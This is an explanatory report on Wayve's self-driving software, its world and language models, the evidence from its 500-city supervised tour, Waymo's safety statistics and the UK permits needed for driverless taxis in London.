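GAIA-2 starts from random noise and gradually turns it into video, for up to five cameras at once. A user can choose the country, weather and road layout, and place vehicles and pedestrians in the scene. GAIA-2 can also turn one sunny recording into versions with rain, snow or darkness in which the car follows the same path. Wayve could vary when the cyclist pulls out or how much of her the van hides, and check how its software responds.

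*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how realistic the videos looked, how naturally things moved, and whether road users appeared where they should. All of these measures improved during training, but they don't show that a car drives better after learning from the videos. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, how much realistic video improves a car's planning is a key open question.

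James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve built GAIA-3 mainly for testing. The model can change the car's path while keeping everything else in the scene as recorded, and it can show the same scene through a different vehicle's cameras. According to Wayve, its simulated tests closely matched real driving in early studies, and testers rejected only a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. James gives no figure for how close the match was.

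Keeping the rest of the scene fixed makes tests easy to repeat, but it means other road users don't react to the car. If the software brakes a second earlier, the simulated cyclist still moves as she did in the recording. This is fine for checking whether the car stops in time, but less useful for testing how two road users respond to each other at a narrow gap.

Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to find out whether such models are good enough for safety testing. Waymo (2026) has also introduced a world model for simulating rare situations. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical uses.

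There is no public evidence that any GAIA model runs in Wayve's cars, but Kendall says the ability to predict what happens next helps the driving model itself. For example, he says this is why the car edges forward at a junction with a blocked view until it can see the road clearly.

### LINGO

LINGO is a pair of Wayve models that combine driving with language. LINGO-1, from September 2023, could comment on a drive and answer questions about it but did not control the car. Wayve trained it on recordings of expert drivers in London explaining aloud what they were doing. It was about 60% as accurate as people on questions about driving, according to an outside summary of Wayve's research, and sometimes made things up.

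LINGO-2, from April 2024, produces both a path and a commentary. A passenger can ask it to pull over or ask why it has slowed down. According to the outside summary, LINGO-2 was the first model of this kind to drive a car on public roads. Wayve has not published either model's parameter count.

It is less clear whether LINGO will reach customers. In autumn 2025, Kendall said that Wayve's demonstrations ran "offboard" because such models were difficult to run on the computers then available in cars. He expected Nvidia's Thor processor to be powerful enough. Nissan's prototype robotaxi has two Thor processors, but Wayve has not announced that LINGO runs in that car or in the London taxis.

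### What sensors do the cars have?

In December 2025, Dickmann rode in a Wayve test car near Stuttgart at the company's invitation and published the most detailed description available of the equipment in a Mustang Mach-E, the model Wayve uses in London. The car had cameras facing in all directions, a radar at the front and a compact set of Nvidia processors under the boot floor, but no lidar. Wayve was planning a newer computer and possibly more radar, so the cars now carrying passengers in London may differ.

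Dickmann was impressed by how the car handled a tight turn in an old town with a delivery van coming the other way. But he considered the radar coverage sparse, and there was no heavy rain, snow or low sun during the ride. He has spent much of his career working on radar, which may have influenced his judgement, but his objection is reasonable.

Unlike that test car, Nissan's prototypes have a lidar. Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis have not announced which sensors their cars with Wayve's software will use. Kendall thinks cameras alone can be enough for driver assistance. For Level 3 and Level 4, he favours cameras and radar all round the car plus a lidar at the front. He says this full set of sensors costs less than $2,000. If the London taxis still have the simpler equipment that Dickmann described, Wayve will probably want to add sensors before it removes the driver.

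### What checks surround the network?

The licensed driver is still the most important check in London. Before a new model reaches the road, Wayve tests it in simulation and puts it through an internal approval process that Kendall calls "safety licensing". Cars built with Qualcomm's package will also have Qualcomm's separate emergency braking.

In Waymo's cars, separate software checks every path that the main model proposes. Wayve has not publicly described an equivalent for the AI Driver. Kendall says the system must be "safe by design", but he is sceptical of people who want to surround an end-to-end network with hard constraints.

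A simple checker would calculate where the proposed path takes the car and brake if there was an obstacle on that path. At 30 km/h on a dry road, a car can stop in about seven metres if the system reacts within a fifth of a second, so the checker would have to detect the cyclist before she was that close. It would also need its own way of detecting her, because low sun could blind both the checker and the main network if they used the same cameras.

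### Can anyone inspect such a network?

Suppose the car passes the cyclist too closely. The software has no separate modules to check, so engineers have to look for the cause among millions of unlabelled internal numbers. Even if they find it, they have to retrain the network rather than correct a line of code. Training it to give cyclists more room might also make it brake unnecessarily for pedestrians on the pavement.

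A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Writing one is harder when nobody can fully trace the system's decisions. Dickmann, who has worked on safety cases for cars, expects end-to-end systems to face their hardest questions on this point, especially when European authorities decide whether to approve them for sale.

Wayve responds partly that tools for examining neural networks have improved. For instance, engineers can train a small additional network to read the cyclist's position from the main network's internal numbers. If the small network can't find her, that is a useful warning. If it can, the main network probably represented her somewhere, but this doesn't prove that it used that information when choosing its path.

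Kendall also suggests that engineers and regulators could prompt a model like LINGO to explain its decisions, but a fluent explanation isn't necessarily true. LINGO-2's explanation might be that the car slowed down for a cyclist, when it had actually responded to a van's brake lights. Engineers could get better evidence by removing the cyclist from a simulated scene and checking whether the car still slows down.

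Wayve also judges the system by systematic testing, which doesn't require explaining every decision. Wayve and the University of Warwick have developed a framework for this called OASISS. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes it as a standard way to test the datasets behind self-driving software against the conditions in which a car is supposed to operate. A Warwick professor has presented it to the United Nations body that works on international vehicle rules. Innovate UK Business Connect says the methods apply both to end-to-end networks and to systems that use AI only in separate modules.

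To see why this could help, suppose a carmaker distinguishes five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, ten kinds of road and six kinds of road user, which gives 1,200 combinations. If the data contains no cyclists on wet roundabouts at night, the developers can collect or simulate some before they approve the software for those conditions. But plenty of data on a combination can still leave out a dangerous case, such as a cyclist towing a trailer, and the network may not learn the right lesson even from good data.

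Systems with separate modules also have this problem, because they use neural networks to recognise cyclists and predict their movements. But they give engineers more places to look for a mistake, and Waymo's approach suggests that a company can keep some of those places while training the whole system together. Wayve could answer much of the objection by publishing how well its tests predict failures on the road, including cases where the tests were wrong.

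## What does driving in 506 cities prove?

In 2025 Wayve tested its software in 506 cities across Europe, North America and Japan, with supervising drivers in the cars. The tests are good evidence that the software can drive on unfamiliar streets without an HD map or special preparation, but weak evidence that it could drive safely without supervision. Wayve has not published how often the drivers took over, and the distance was too short to measure the rate of serious crashes, which are rare.

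### The AI-500 Roadshow

On its AI-500 Roadshow, Wayve set out to drive in 500 cities by the end of the year with a single driving model, without retraining it or writing code for particular regions. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first three legs, which covered 90 cities in 90 days. The cars drove round hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps, through storms in Montana and along narrow back streets in Yokohama. They logged more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. That is about 110 hours a day, so Wayve probably had a dozen or more cars on the road at once.

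Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of these cities and only sparse data, supplied by carmakers and other partners, from another 47%. It describes 62% of the cities as new to its test fleet. These are probably almost the same cities as the 61% with sparse or no data, and Wayve's own cars had already driven in the rest.

Later legs went to the US East Coast and to more of Europe and Japan. Over the whole tour, the cars covered 1.45 million kilometres in 46,347 hours, according to an outside summary of Wayve's research. That works out to an average of 31 km/h. The February 2026 press release on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website gives only "more than 500" cities. The figure of 506 appears in the outside summary and in Sacra's *Generalizable Driving Models Enable Expansion*. The summary lists a Wayve post, *AI-500 Roadshow: 500 Cities and What We Learned*, among its sources.

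The press release also breaks the cities down by how much local data Wayve had beforehand. It had none for 219 cities, less than 10 kilometres for 260, and less than 100 kilometres for "a further 81". These numbers add up to 560, more than the number of cities, so some of the groups must overlap. The likeliest explanation is that the 260 include the 219. The outside summary supports this, because it puts the share of cities with less than 100 kilometres at 67%, and 260 plus 81 is 67% of 506. On that reading, the cities divide as follows:

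| Local data before the tour | Cities | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 219 | 43% |
| Some, but under 10 km | 41 | 8% |
| 10 to 100 km | 81 | 16% |
| 100 km or more | 165 | 33% |

The 41 and the 165 are inferred, and Wayve has not published either figure. If they are right, about half of the cities after the first 90 were completely new to the model, a much larger share than at the start. Even 100 kilometres takes only about three hours to drive at the tour's average speed, so Wayve had hardly any local data for two-thirds of the cities.

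It is less clear what Wayve counts as a city. Fabris's slides about Wayve describe the first stage as "90 major cities", but one of the places was Schwyz, a Swiss town of about 15,000 people. The slides give Minato in Japan as an example of a city with no data. If this is the Minato in central Tokyo, it is a district of a city where Wayve's own fleet collects training data. Wayve also names Chiyoda, a neighbouring district, as a stop on the tour, so it may have counted two adjacent districts of Tokyo as separate cities.

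### What "zero-shot" means here

In machine learning, a zero-shot test gives a model a task in a new setting without first training it on data from that setting. Wayve uses roughly this definition in its press release, but applies the term to every city on the tour because it did no city-specific fine-tuning before testing. The tour included London, where Wayve had been collecting data for years, so the London drives were zero-shot only in the sense that Wayve hadn't fine-tuned the model specifically for London.

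The 219 cities without local data do test how the model handles new places. Even there, according to the outside summary, the model received settings for the country and the side of the road on which people drive. This is reasonable, since a tourist who hires a car also knows which country she is in. But the model can only learn what a country setting means from data recorded in that country, so the tour probably tested it more on new cities in familiar countries than on new countries.

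Wayve's training data came from more than 70 countries, so this may not matter much commercially. A carmaker selling cars in Italy cares whether the system works in Varese, for which Wayve had no data, not whether the training data included any Italian roads.

### What Wayve has not published

Readers can't judge how well the model drove without knowing how often the supervising drivers took over and why. Wayve has not given an intervention rate for the tour, overall or by city. It presents the tour as a success but doesn't define what would have counted as failure in a city.

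The missing intervention rate could make an enormous difference. If the drivers took over once every 50 kilometres, and one takeover in 100 prevented a crash that would have injured someone, the cars would have had 290 such crashes over 1.45 million kilometres without those takeovers. At one takeover every 1,000 kilometres, they would have had about 15. Human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates would have had three or four over the same distance. Both intervention rates are invented, and both are compatible with everything Wayve has published about the tour.

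Wayve also hasn't explained how it chose the routes. Driving through a city centre at rush hour and driving on a ring road on a Sunday morning both count as driving in a city. The average was about 2,900 kilometres per city, but most of the driving may have been in a few large cities or on the roads between them.

It is also unclear whether the model stayed the same all year. Wayve reports that one model drove in the first 90 cities without retraining. For the whole tour, the press release describes "a single global AI Driver model", which could mean a model that Wayve improved between legs. A version trained on recordings from the spring would have had an advantage in the autumn. Improving the model would be sensible, but the tour would then have tested different software at different stages.

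An intervention rate would also need explanation. When a Tech Brew (2025) reporter rode along at the tour's Detroit stop, the safety operator took over after a construction worker gestured at the car. The software might have misunderstood the gesture, or it might have responded correctly a second later if the operator had waited. Wayve can check by replaying the moment in its simulator. A cautious operator would produce a high intervention rate even with good software, so the useful figure is the number of takeovers that prevented something dangerous.

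### Learning to drive in America

Wayve has published more about an earlier test of how its software adapts to a new country, releasing results in March 2025 from its first months in the United States. Without American data, the model drove much worse than it did in Britain. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that it improved fivefold after 100 hours of American driving data and 40-fold after 500 hours. Collecting the 500 hours took eight weeks.

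The outside summary lists things the model had to learn, such as four-way stops, right turns at a red light, and joining a freeway from a short slip road. EV Magazine reports that by the end it was driving about as well as it did in Britain, but Autonomous Vehicle International says only that it was "approaching" the British level.

This result is impressive if the measure is sound. At 30 km/h, 500 hours is about 15,000 kilometres, which a handful of cars can cover in two months. Wayve could plausibly do the same in each new country where it has a customer.

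But the result also shows how much worse the model can drive when it first enters a new country. If a 40-fold improvement brought it up to its British level, it must have started about 40 times worse. A car that needed help every 200 kilometres in London (an invented figure) would at first have needed it every five kilometres in San Francisco. We can't tell from these multiples how good the British level was.

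According to the outside summary, the model's first performance in Germany, before any German training, was three times as good as its first performance in the United States. The summary suggests this is because German driving is more like British driving. Another possible reason is that the model had already learned from American data to drive on the right. If so, each new country should make the next one easier, as Wayve hopes. On the same scale, though, the model's first performance in Germany would still be about 13 times worse than its performance in Britain.

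By the time of the tour, Wayve had training data from all three continents, so the tour is consistent with the American test. Data from the country where the car is driving seems to help a great deal. Data from the particular city may matter much less, but Wayve hasn't published the figures that would confirm this.

### How far must a car drive to prove that it is safe?

Suppose Wayve had removed the supervising drivers and the cars had injured nobody in *n* kilometres. We could then say with 95% confidence that their true rate of injury crashes was no higher than 3/*n* per kilometre.

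The 3 comes from a short calculation. Assume that crashes happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is then

e^(−*rn*).

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which means *r* is about 3/*n*. If the true crash rate were any higher, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without a crash would be below 5%.

The first 90 cities involved about 10,000 hours of driving. At an assumed 30 km/h, that is 300,000 kilometres, so the upper limit would be one injury crash per 100,000 kilometres. Human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates have one about every 430,000 kilometres, according to the benchmark on Waymo's Safety Impact page. Software four times as dangerous as those drivers would therefore have had a little over a 5% chance of driving in the first 90 cities without an injury crash, compared with about 50% for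 an average human driver.

More serious crashes are rarer, so ruling out a high rate takes much more driving. The next table gives the distance a car would have to drive without a single such event to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. The first two rows use Waymo's benchmarks, and the last uses the approximate US rate of road deaths.

| Event | Human rate | Distance needed without one | First 90 cities | Whole tour |
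|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crash with any injury | 1 per 430,000 km | 1.3 million km | 23% of it | 113% of it |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 1 per 7.7 million km | 23 million km | 1.3% | 6% |
| Road death | about 1 per 130 million km | about 400 million km | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

If nobody had been supervising and nobody had been hurt, the whole tour would have been just long enough to compare the car with human drivers on injuries of any kind, but far too short for serious injuries and deaths. The required distance is also longer where human drivers are safer. In Phoenix, where they have about half as many injury crashes per kilometre as the average in the table, the car would need 2.5 million kilometres instead of 1.3 million.

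One crash would raise the necessary distance by more than half, because the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7. The rule also holds only if the software and the driving conditions stay the same. A company that changes its software every few weeks can't drive 400 million kilometres with each version, so it has to argue that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

Driving in many cities leaves little evidence about each one. If Wayve had divided the distance equally, each city would have had about 2,900 kilometres. Driving that far without an injury would show only that the car has fewer than one injury crash every 950 kilometres or so, which is far too weak a limit to show that it is safe. Results from different cities can be combined only if the risk is similar in all of them, which is part of what the tour was meant to test.

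Supervising drivers were present throughout the tour, so even a crash-free record would be evidence only of how the software performs with a trained person supervising it.

No company can log hundreds of millions of driverless kilometres before its first driverless ride, so a crash record can't be the test for starting. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a software release is ready, then checks that judgement against its crash record. Wayve could do the same, and the interventions from its tour would be useful evidence for its safety case.

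### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has by far the best public evidence on driverless safety. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

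The latest peer-reviewed paper behind Waymo's method is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had earlier found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023, so the advantage has held up as the distance grew.

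#### Comparing the cars with people

Comparing Waymo fairly with human drivers is hard because people don't report all their crashes. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the American road safety regulator, while human drivers often settle minor damage between themselves. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag. It also assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes, and raises the human rate to make up for them. Without this correction, which favours Waymo, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

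Waymo takes the human rates from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo car.

Both sides of the comparison also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but it would seem twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

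#### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crash reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024. As *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with nobody driving.

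Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 81% figure nearly matches Waymo's own, although the researchers selected the crashes differently. But the study isn't fully independent, because it relies on Waymo's crash reports and the mileage it publishes voluntarily.

Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes get reported to the police. That is plausible, because Waymo's own figures for the city show 90% fewer injury crashes, and people are more likely to report a crash that injures someone than one that only damages a car.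 But the two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't prove that inconsistent reporting is the cause.

#### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver is far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful taxi driver might do much better, and a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary Uber would want to know how the robotaxi compares with that driver.

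Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers or taxi drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rates properly. It does use an alert, sober driver as the standard when it tests collision avoidance before release. The average driver is the right standard for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent when they replace ordinary driving, while the alert driver is a better standard for judging how well a company has done its job. An 82% reduction is so large that Waymo probably beats many sober drivers too, but the crash data can't show by how much.

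About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had only 48% fewer of these than human drivers did, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, so another driver probably hit the Waymo in most of these rear-end crashes. The software can't fully prevent that, although braking more predictably might help.

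The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the American national average, about three people would die in 437 million kilometres of human driving. That is too few to measure a difference reliably, and the national average includes rural roads and freeways that these figures leave out.

### Do the American results apply to London?

Waymo's record in different American cities gives some reason for optimism. Its injury crash rate is similar in all five, even though the human rate varies a lot:

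| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million km | Human drivers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| San Francisco | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Los Angeles | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Austin | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Atlanta area | 0.50 | 4.0 |

A system that had only learned the quirks of Phoenix would probably have done much worse in San Francisco. But in all of these cities, people drive on the right, the street layouts and traffic laws are American, and there is hardly any snow. An article from the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, adapted from a Wayve press release, points out that British road layouts and traffic laws differ from those of the American cities where most Level 4 testing has taken place. This is correct, although Wayve has an interest in making the point.

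British drivers are also harder to beat on safety than American ones. Britain has roughly one road death for every 330 million kilometres of driving, compared with one for every 130 million in the United States. So if Waymo's cars crashed as often in London as in San Francisco, their advantage over human drivers would probably be smaller in London. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of British drivers, a robotaxi fleet would need to drive about a billion kilometres without a death.

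Waymo doesn't assume that its American record carries over to London. Its cars had driven 170 million miles without a driver in the United States by the time it let its software drive in London. As Waymo (2026) described in April, it first tested the cars on a closed course in Britain and had people drive them for tens of thousands of miles around London. It then used recordings from those drives to build a simulated London and trained the software there. When the software began driving the real cars, trained specialists sat behind the wheel.

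This makes the contrast between the two companies smaller than Wayve's marketing suggests. Waymo's human drivers covered perhaps a few times the distance in London that Wayve's 500 hours of American driving covered. But Waymo uses the recordings to prepare for a driverless service, which is much harder than matching the software's supervised performance in another country.

### Other companies that drive in many places

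Wayve describes itself as the first and only self-driving company to drive zero-shot in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan in a single year. This may well be true as worded, because the claim covers all three regions and Tesla did not yet offer its supervised driving system to customers across Europe and Japan in 2025. But Tesla's customers use that system all over North America, surely in more than 500 cities, and Tesla doesn't make a separate version for each one. That should also count as zero-shot by Wayve's loose definition.

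Even so, Tesla has been slow to start a driverless service, despite billions of kilometres of supervised driving. Its paid driverless Cybercab robotaxi service in Austin began in September 2026 with only a few cars, at a launch closed to the press and public, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. IIHS points out that companies other than Waymo don't report their driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated.

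City counts can also be misleading. NVIDIA offers a dataset of driving in more than 2,500 cities and 25 countries, about five times as many cities as Wayve visited. It contains only 1,727 hours of recordings, an average of about 40 minutes per city. The recordings are useful for training, but they don't measure how well any software drives.

In June 2026 Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving lorries, announced that its software could drive a new model of Volvo lorry without any new data from that vehicle. For a company that sells to several carmakers, this may be as valuable as handling new cities, because a change of vehicle moves the cameras and alters how the car brakes and steers. Wayve's published result is more modest. According to the outside summary, 100 hours of data from a new vehicle improved its model's performance eightfold, which suggests that the model needs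 some retraining for each new car.

### What the tour is worth to Wayve

The tour is most relevant to driver assistance, because carmakers such as Nissan and Mercedes-Benz would like to sell the same system in dozens of countries without mapping each town. Wayve has shown that its software can at least operate under those conditions, in far more places than a prepared demonstration route could cover. The carmakers can get intervention rates from Wayve privately or measure their own, so they may know much more than the public about how pleasant such a car would be to use.

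The tour makes it more likely that Wayve can start supervised robotaxi testing in a new city within days. But Wayve doesn't yet run a driverless service in any of the 506 cities, and it still keeps a driver in the car even in London, the city its software is best prepared for. For driverless services, then, Sacra is wrong to call Wayve the clearest proof that expanding to a new city no longer takes months of mapping and local validation.

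Wayve could make the tour much more informative by publishing the rate of safety-critical interventions in the 219 cities for which it had no data, alongside the rate on similar roads in the 165 or so for which it had at least 100 kilometres of data. If the two rates were close, that would be strong evidence that local data hardly matters. If they were also low, that would strengthen the case for eventually removing the driver. A large gap would suggest that Wayve still has to prepare its software for each city before it can offer driverless rides there.

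## Why do Wayve's London rides still have a driver?

Wayve and Uber run their London rides under private hire licences, the ordinary licences for pre-booked cars, which require a licensed driver at the wheel. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a government permit to carry passengers without a driver. By early December, no company appeared to have got one for London, and Wayve had not published evidence that its software would meet the safety standard.

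### The service on Uber

When a rider in London requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort, the app may offer a Wayve car at no extra cost. The rider sees the fare in advance and can switch to an ordinary car before the Wayve car arrives. Riders unlock the doors with the app. A screen in the car, available in 64 languages, shows the path the software is planning. At the launch on 3 September, Wayve said the cars would go anywhere in London except the airports.

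The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with small radar units, and camera pods on the roof and mirrors, according to Ingham (2026) in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport and licenses its taxis, approved up to 15 of them for a one-year trial. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, counted 12 at the launch. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) gives 15, which may be the number TfL approved rather than the number at the launch.

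Few Londoners will get a Wayve car by chance. The fleet has 12 cars, and Kersley puts the number of other licensed drivers on the Uber app at 45,000, or about 3,750 for each Wayve car. By August, 100,000 people had told Uber they were interested in a robotaxi ride.

Early passengers described uneventful rides. Members of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, took a 15-minute ride through Islington in June. Caroline Russell, who chairs the Assembly's transport committee, called it smooth and "really quite dull", according to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026). According to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), Bloomberg's Olivia Solon rode on a wet morning in launch week and described the driver's hands as still hovering over the steering wheel.

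An uneventful ride is a good sign, especially in London. Kendall told CBS News that the city has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as San Francisco, and more than ten times as much roadwork. But Wayve and Uber do not appear to have published figures for trips, interventions or incidents by early December.

Even complete figures would come from a small sample. If 12 cars each made 20 trips a day of 8 kilometres (the trip count and distance are invented), the fleet would have driven about 170,000 kilometres in its first three months. An average human driver in the American cities where Waymo operates would probably cover that distance without an injury crash. The interventions would be more informative because there should be many more of them than injury crashes.

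### What the private hire licence requires

A company can test self-driving software on British roads without a special permit or TfL's agreement. The car must be roadworthy and insured, and a qualified person must be ready to take control, as a government official explains in a letter to the Assembly (Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*). A company that carries paying passengers must also follow the rules for taxis and private hire cars.

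These rules require the operator, the driver and the car to hold licences from the same authority, which Ingham calls a "triple lock". TfL granted the last of the three in August, when it licensed the modified Mach-Es. Uber said inspectors had confirmed that the cars met TfL's policy and safety standards. But TfL was licensing cars with drivers, so its approval does not establish that the software can drive safely alone.

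Wayve's London cars are not legally self-driving, so the person in the driver's seat is the driver in law, even when the software is steering and her hands are in her lap. If the car clips a cyclist, she is responsible for it just as any other driver would be.

Wayve and Uber could have applied for the new permit and still kept a driver in the car, because the scheme also covers trials that work towards driverless vehicles. The private hire route was probably easier. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) warns that existing licences may be "difficult and cumbersome" for automated services, but having an ordinary licensed driver in the car removes most of the difficulty.

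### What a driverless service needs

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the new permit, called an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit. Regulations that took effect on 15 May 2026 (SI 2026/439) opened it to applicants. A driverless taxi needs two other approvals as well:

| Approval | Who decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | Vehicle Certification Agency, for the transport secretary | Exempts the car from rules it can't meet without a driver, and sets conditions for its use |
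| Listing as self-driving | Transport secretary | Recognises in law that the car can drive itself safely in certain conditions |
| APS permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), with TfL's consent | Lets the operator carry passengers |

Without an exemption, a 1986 rule on leaving vehicles unattended would stop a driverless taxi. To get one, Wayve has to show that its software, vehicle and operations are safe enough without a driver.

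The process starts with informal talks, in which the company describes its car, software and commercial plans to the two agencies and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The company then submits an application, and officials check that it is complete. They may ask for a demonstration before they accept the application for full assessment.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", which is a higher standard than the average driver. Assessors review the company's safety case, simulation methods and procedures for managing safety, rather than checking its crash rate against a fixed limit.

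The software must do all the driving without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Staff in a control room may send the car guidance but not drive it. The operator also needs insurance, protection against hacking, a maintenance system and a plan for emergencies. Once the cars are running, it must notify the authorities of a reportable event, such as a collision, within 24 hours of learning of it, and submit a fuller report within 30 days.

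Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) notes that an operator must show good repute and financial standing to get an APS permit. If DVSA is content with the application, it asks TfL for consent, and TfL has six weeks to decide. For example, if DVSA asked on 1 February 2027, TfL would have until 14 March. If TfL missed that date, or refused without giving written reasons, it would legally count as having consented.

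National agencies judge how well the car drives, so TfL doesn't have to. It can consider almost anything else, including the number of cars, the area they serve, where they park and how far they drive empty. The Act sets no criteria, so TfL could presumably refuse a safe service because it would add to congestion. A refusal ends the application, and the Act provides no specific right of appeal.

TfL's consent covers only London. If Uber wanted to take passengers to Watford, just outside the boundary, it would need the consent of the licensing authority there too, though the government doesn't expect such cross-border services during the pilot.

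DVSA also consults the emergency services and any traffic authority that the service would substantially affect, then decides whether to grant the permit. A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

### What changes in 2027

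The government calls the current arrangements a pilot and plans to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027. Full authorisation will then replace the listing of vehicles, and the law will split responsibility for a driverless taxi between three roles.

An "authorised self-driving entity", probably the software developer or the carmaker, will be responsible for making sure the car meets the self-driving standard and continues to meet it. A "no user-in-charge operator" will look after the car day to day and deal with problems during a journey. The APS permit holder will provide the passenger service. One company can fill more than one role. In London, Wayve could be the authorised entity, Uber the permit holder, and either Uber or a fleet specialist the operator, but the companies have not announced such a division.

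If a driverless car then clipped the cyclist in Camden, investigators would trace a software fault to the first company, and a dirty camera or a slow response from the control room to the second. During the pilot these duties are less clearly divided, and the permit holder and its partners have to cover all of them. The cyclist's claim would be simpler in the pilot, because a 2018 law makes the insurer liable for an accident that a listed car causes while driving itself.

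The full regime will also make the APS permit effectively compulsory for driverless passenger services. Until then, an operator can in theory try to use the older taxi and private hire licences. A company that got a 12-month permit in spring 2027 would probably have to move to the new system before the permit expired, which may make a short pilot less attractive.

### Who is responsible for the delay?

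The government wanted driverless pilots to start in spring 2026, but the regulations did not take effect until mid-May. On 4 September, Popa reported that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026) reported that by mid-October none of the three prospective services (Uber with Wayve, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu) had formally applied for a permit. In early December there was still no sign of an application or a permit.

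Kersley writes that anonymous sources told the Financial Times TfL was to blame because it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed. The technology industry's trade body, techUK (2026), likewise wrote in July that driverless services would arrive this year, pending TfL's approval of applications "now under consideration". If Wright is correct, those applications must have been informal proposals.

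TfL has promised guidance on when it will consent, but has given no publication date. A spokesperson told Ingham that any new vehicle it licenses must fit its aim of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on London's roads by 2041. Its director of strategy, Christina Calderato, told the Assembly's transport committee that TfL can't attach conditions to a permit it doesn't issue, and has no further role once the cars are on the street. TfL has good reason to work out its terms before the first application arrives, because it can't withdraw its consent later if the cars block bus lanes.

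Kersley spent two weeks talking to current and former TfL staff, the companies and researchers, and attributes the delay to fighting within TfL, the limits of the technology and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall. National politics may also have slowed things. Keir Starmer's government was keen on robotaxis, Wright recalls, but Andy Burnham's seems to have been uneasy about the pace.

The missing guidance can explain only part of the delay. A company that was ready could apply without it, and TfL would have to answer within six weeks. A refusal would end the application, so it makes sense to find out first what TfL wants. But the guidance doesn't affect whether a car can drive safely by itself. A driverless car without passengers doesn't need an APS permit, so a company should be able to seek the other two approvals and send empty cars round London without TfL's consent, but none is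 known to have done so.

Popa says the reason for the driver is "legal rather than technical", which is correct for the present service because its licence requires a driver however good the software is. But before removing the driver, Wayve would still have to show that the software met the standard and that the car could cope with a failed brake or computer. Wayve has not said whether its Mach-Es have the backup systems for this. A legal route to removing the driver exists, though nobody has completed it, so CBS News is slightly wrong to report that London's regulators don't yet allow full autonomy.

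### What the London Assembly found

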